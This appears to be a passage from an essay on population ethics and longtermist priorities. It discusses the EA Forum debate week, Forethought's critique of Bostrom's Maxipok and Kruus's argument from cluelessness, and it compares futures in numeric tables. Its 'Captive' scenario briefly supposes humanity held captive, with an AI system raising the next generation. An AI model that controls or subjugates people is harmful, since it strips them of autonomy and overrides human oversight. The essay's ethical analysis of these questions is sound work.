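People can try to improve the long-term future by making extinction less likely or by making survival go better. During the *Existential Choices Debate Week*, from 17 to 23 March 2025, users of the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main online forum, debated whether additional effort is better spent on making "our extinction" less likely than on improving the futures in which we survive. Users could place their avatars on a line from "strong disagree" to "strong agree" and add comments (Tremlett, 2025, *Announcing*). "Our" meant all intelligent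 life that originated on Earth, so a world of intelligent machines without humans wouldn't count as extinction.

The five futures show how much the answer depends on population ethics. Suppose that if humanity survives, there is a 90% chance of Free and a 10% chance of Captive, and that extinction means killing the existing person at 4. The table gives the expected gain, for each existing person, from preventing an extinction that would otherwise happen and from turning Captive into Free. The "misery only" rows give no weight to new people's happiness.

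| What counts | New people per existing person | Preventing extinction | Turning Captive into Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing people only | Any number | 6 | 0 |
| Total welfare | 3 | 26.1 | 39 |
| Total welfare | 300 | 2,016 | 3,900 |
| Misery only | 3 | 4.5 | 15 |
| Misery only | 300 | −144 | 1,500 |

Only the narrowest view favours preventing extinction over turning Captive into Free when the two projects are equally likely to succeed. On the total view, turning Captive into Free is worth 1.5 to 2 times as much as preventing extinction, so preventing extinction could still rank first if it were modestly easier. On the misery-only view, preventing extinction makes things worse once there are more than 12 new people for each existing one.

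That last result comes from minimising expected harm, which Thomas rejected because it would also forbid ordinary parenthood. On his own approach, each new person here has an expected welfare of 6.7, so preventing extinction isn't wrong. But the reason to prevent it comes mainly from the people extinction would kill.

It matters, then, whether we can do anything to improve the futures in which we survive. One contributor to the EA Forum debate noticed that people kept asking what we could do to make the future better. David Manheim asks in the title of his post for the debate week whether increasing the value of futures is tractable.

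Forethought thinks it is, and argues against a principle of Bostrom's called Maxipok, which tells us to maximise the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe. Let P be that probability and K the expected value of the future if we avoid one. The gain from an action x, compared with doing nothing useful (b), is

(Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b).

The part before the plus sign is the action's existential impact, and the rest is its trajectory impact.

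In Forethought's example, a strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to zero, but would permanently make the future 5% less valuable through authoritarian control and a loss of diversity. If the future is worth 100, eliminating the extinction risk adds 1 and the permanent loss subtracts 5. Under Maxipok, we should create the government even though doing so lowers the future's expected value by 4.

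Forethought rejects the claim that almost every future would be either nearly worthless or close to the best possible. Maxipok would be reasonable if that claim were true. But a dictator might learn what is good and not care, or groups with different values might divide up the future's resources. The outcome would then be somewhere in between, like Mixed.

The formula needs one more term to rank Empty above Captive, because P covers both extinction and permanent misery. Suppose an action makes Captive less likely and the killing of everyone more likely by the same amount. P doesn't change, so the action scores zero, even though the killing is better than Captive on both the total view and the harm-minimisation view.

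This doesn't mean that anyone should work towards the killing. Forethought's suggestions for improving survival include preventing any single country or company from dominating the institutions that govern advanced AI, requiring governments to renew major treaties regularly, and temporarily banning the settlement of space. Total utilitarians and victim-based theorists can support all of these together, much as suffering-focused writers hope to cooperate with people who have other values.

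### Not knowing whether the future will be good

The 90% and 10% in the table are invented, and we may have no good way to replace them. Kruus (2025) argues in *Axiological Cluelessness*, a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, that the usual case for preventing extinction needs the future to be good on balance as well as large. With 10¹⁴ future lives, cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth a million lives, but only if future lives are good on average for a very long time.

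Kruus borrows an argument from Popper to suggest that we can't know this. Human history depends heavily on the growth of knowledge, and we can't predict future knowledge, because if we could, we would already have it. Forecasters also have a poor record. In the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research, experts' political and economic predictions were close to chance after five years, whereas the case for preventing extinction relies on assumptions about millions or billions of years.

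Kruus distinguishes a strong and a weak form of this ignorance. In the strong form, our evidence about whether the distant future will be good or bad is perfectly balanced, so its expected value is zero. Preventing extinction is then worth only what it does for people in the near term, and Kruus finds that this does less good per dollar than some global health charities. In our table, a total utilitarian in this position would value preventing extinction at 6, the same as someone who cares only about existing people. In the weak form, we are ignorant enough that we should adjust our estimates, and the result also depends on how many people we expect to live.

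The strong form is hard to establish. Being unable to predict economic growth in 2100 doesn't show that good and bad futures are exactly equally likely, and even a slight imbalance matters enormously when the numbers are large. Forethought also argues that this century's decisions could settle values and institutions permanently. If so, we might learn something about the distant future by predicting events over decades.

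Ignorance about the future matters more for some of the rival theories than for others. On the misery-only view, we don't need to know whether the future is good on balance, since any long future will almost certainly contain miserable people. Turning Captive into Free is an improvement on every theory that counts future people, however likely Captive was. But we still have to know which actions today would do this, and Kruus's evidence about forecasting is as much a problem here as for preventing extinction.

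### Choices that include a better future

So far, the ranking of Empty above Captive has mattered most when they are the only options. But people who fear Captive usually think something better is still possible. The table applies the harm-minimisation view to sets of options that also include a populated future better than Captive. In every future, the existing person has 10, and A, B and C are the same people.

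| Options | Harm in Empty | Harm in Captive | Harm in the other future | What we may choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty, Captive | 0 | 15 | – | Empty |
| Empty, Captive, Mixed | 0 | 31 | 5 | Empty |
| Empty, Captive, Subordinate | 0 | 21 | 0 | Empty or Subordinate |
| Empty, Captive, Free | 0 | 39 | 0 | Empty or Free |

Adding Free removes the requirement to choose Empty, and so does adding Subordinate, as long as nothing better is available. If the existing person would be even slightly happier with successors, we have to choose the populated future. Adding Mixed changes nothing, because C still has a complaint. A realistic version of Free would also include a few people like C, so the harm-minimisation view would still require choosing Empty. Theories that let good lives offset bad ones avoid this result.

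In reality nobody can simply choose Free or Empty. We can only make Free more or less likely, for example by delaying a dangerous system or sharing control of it more widely. A government could make extinction more likely, but it would probably do so by killing people, and it couldn't get eight billion people to agree to have no more children.

The preference for Empty matters most to people who already know they can't escape captivity and have to decide whether to have children. They have good reason not to, and almost every theory discussed here would support that choice. But in Captive, an AI system raises the next generation, so these people might not get to decide.
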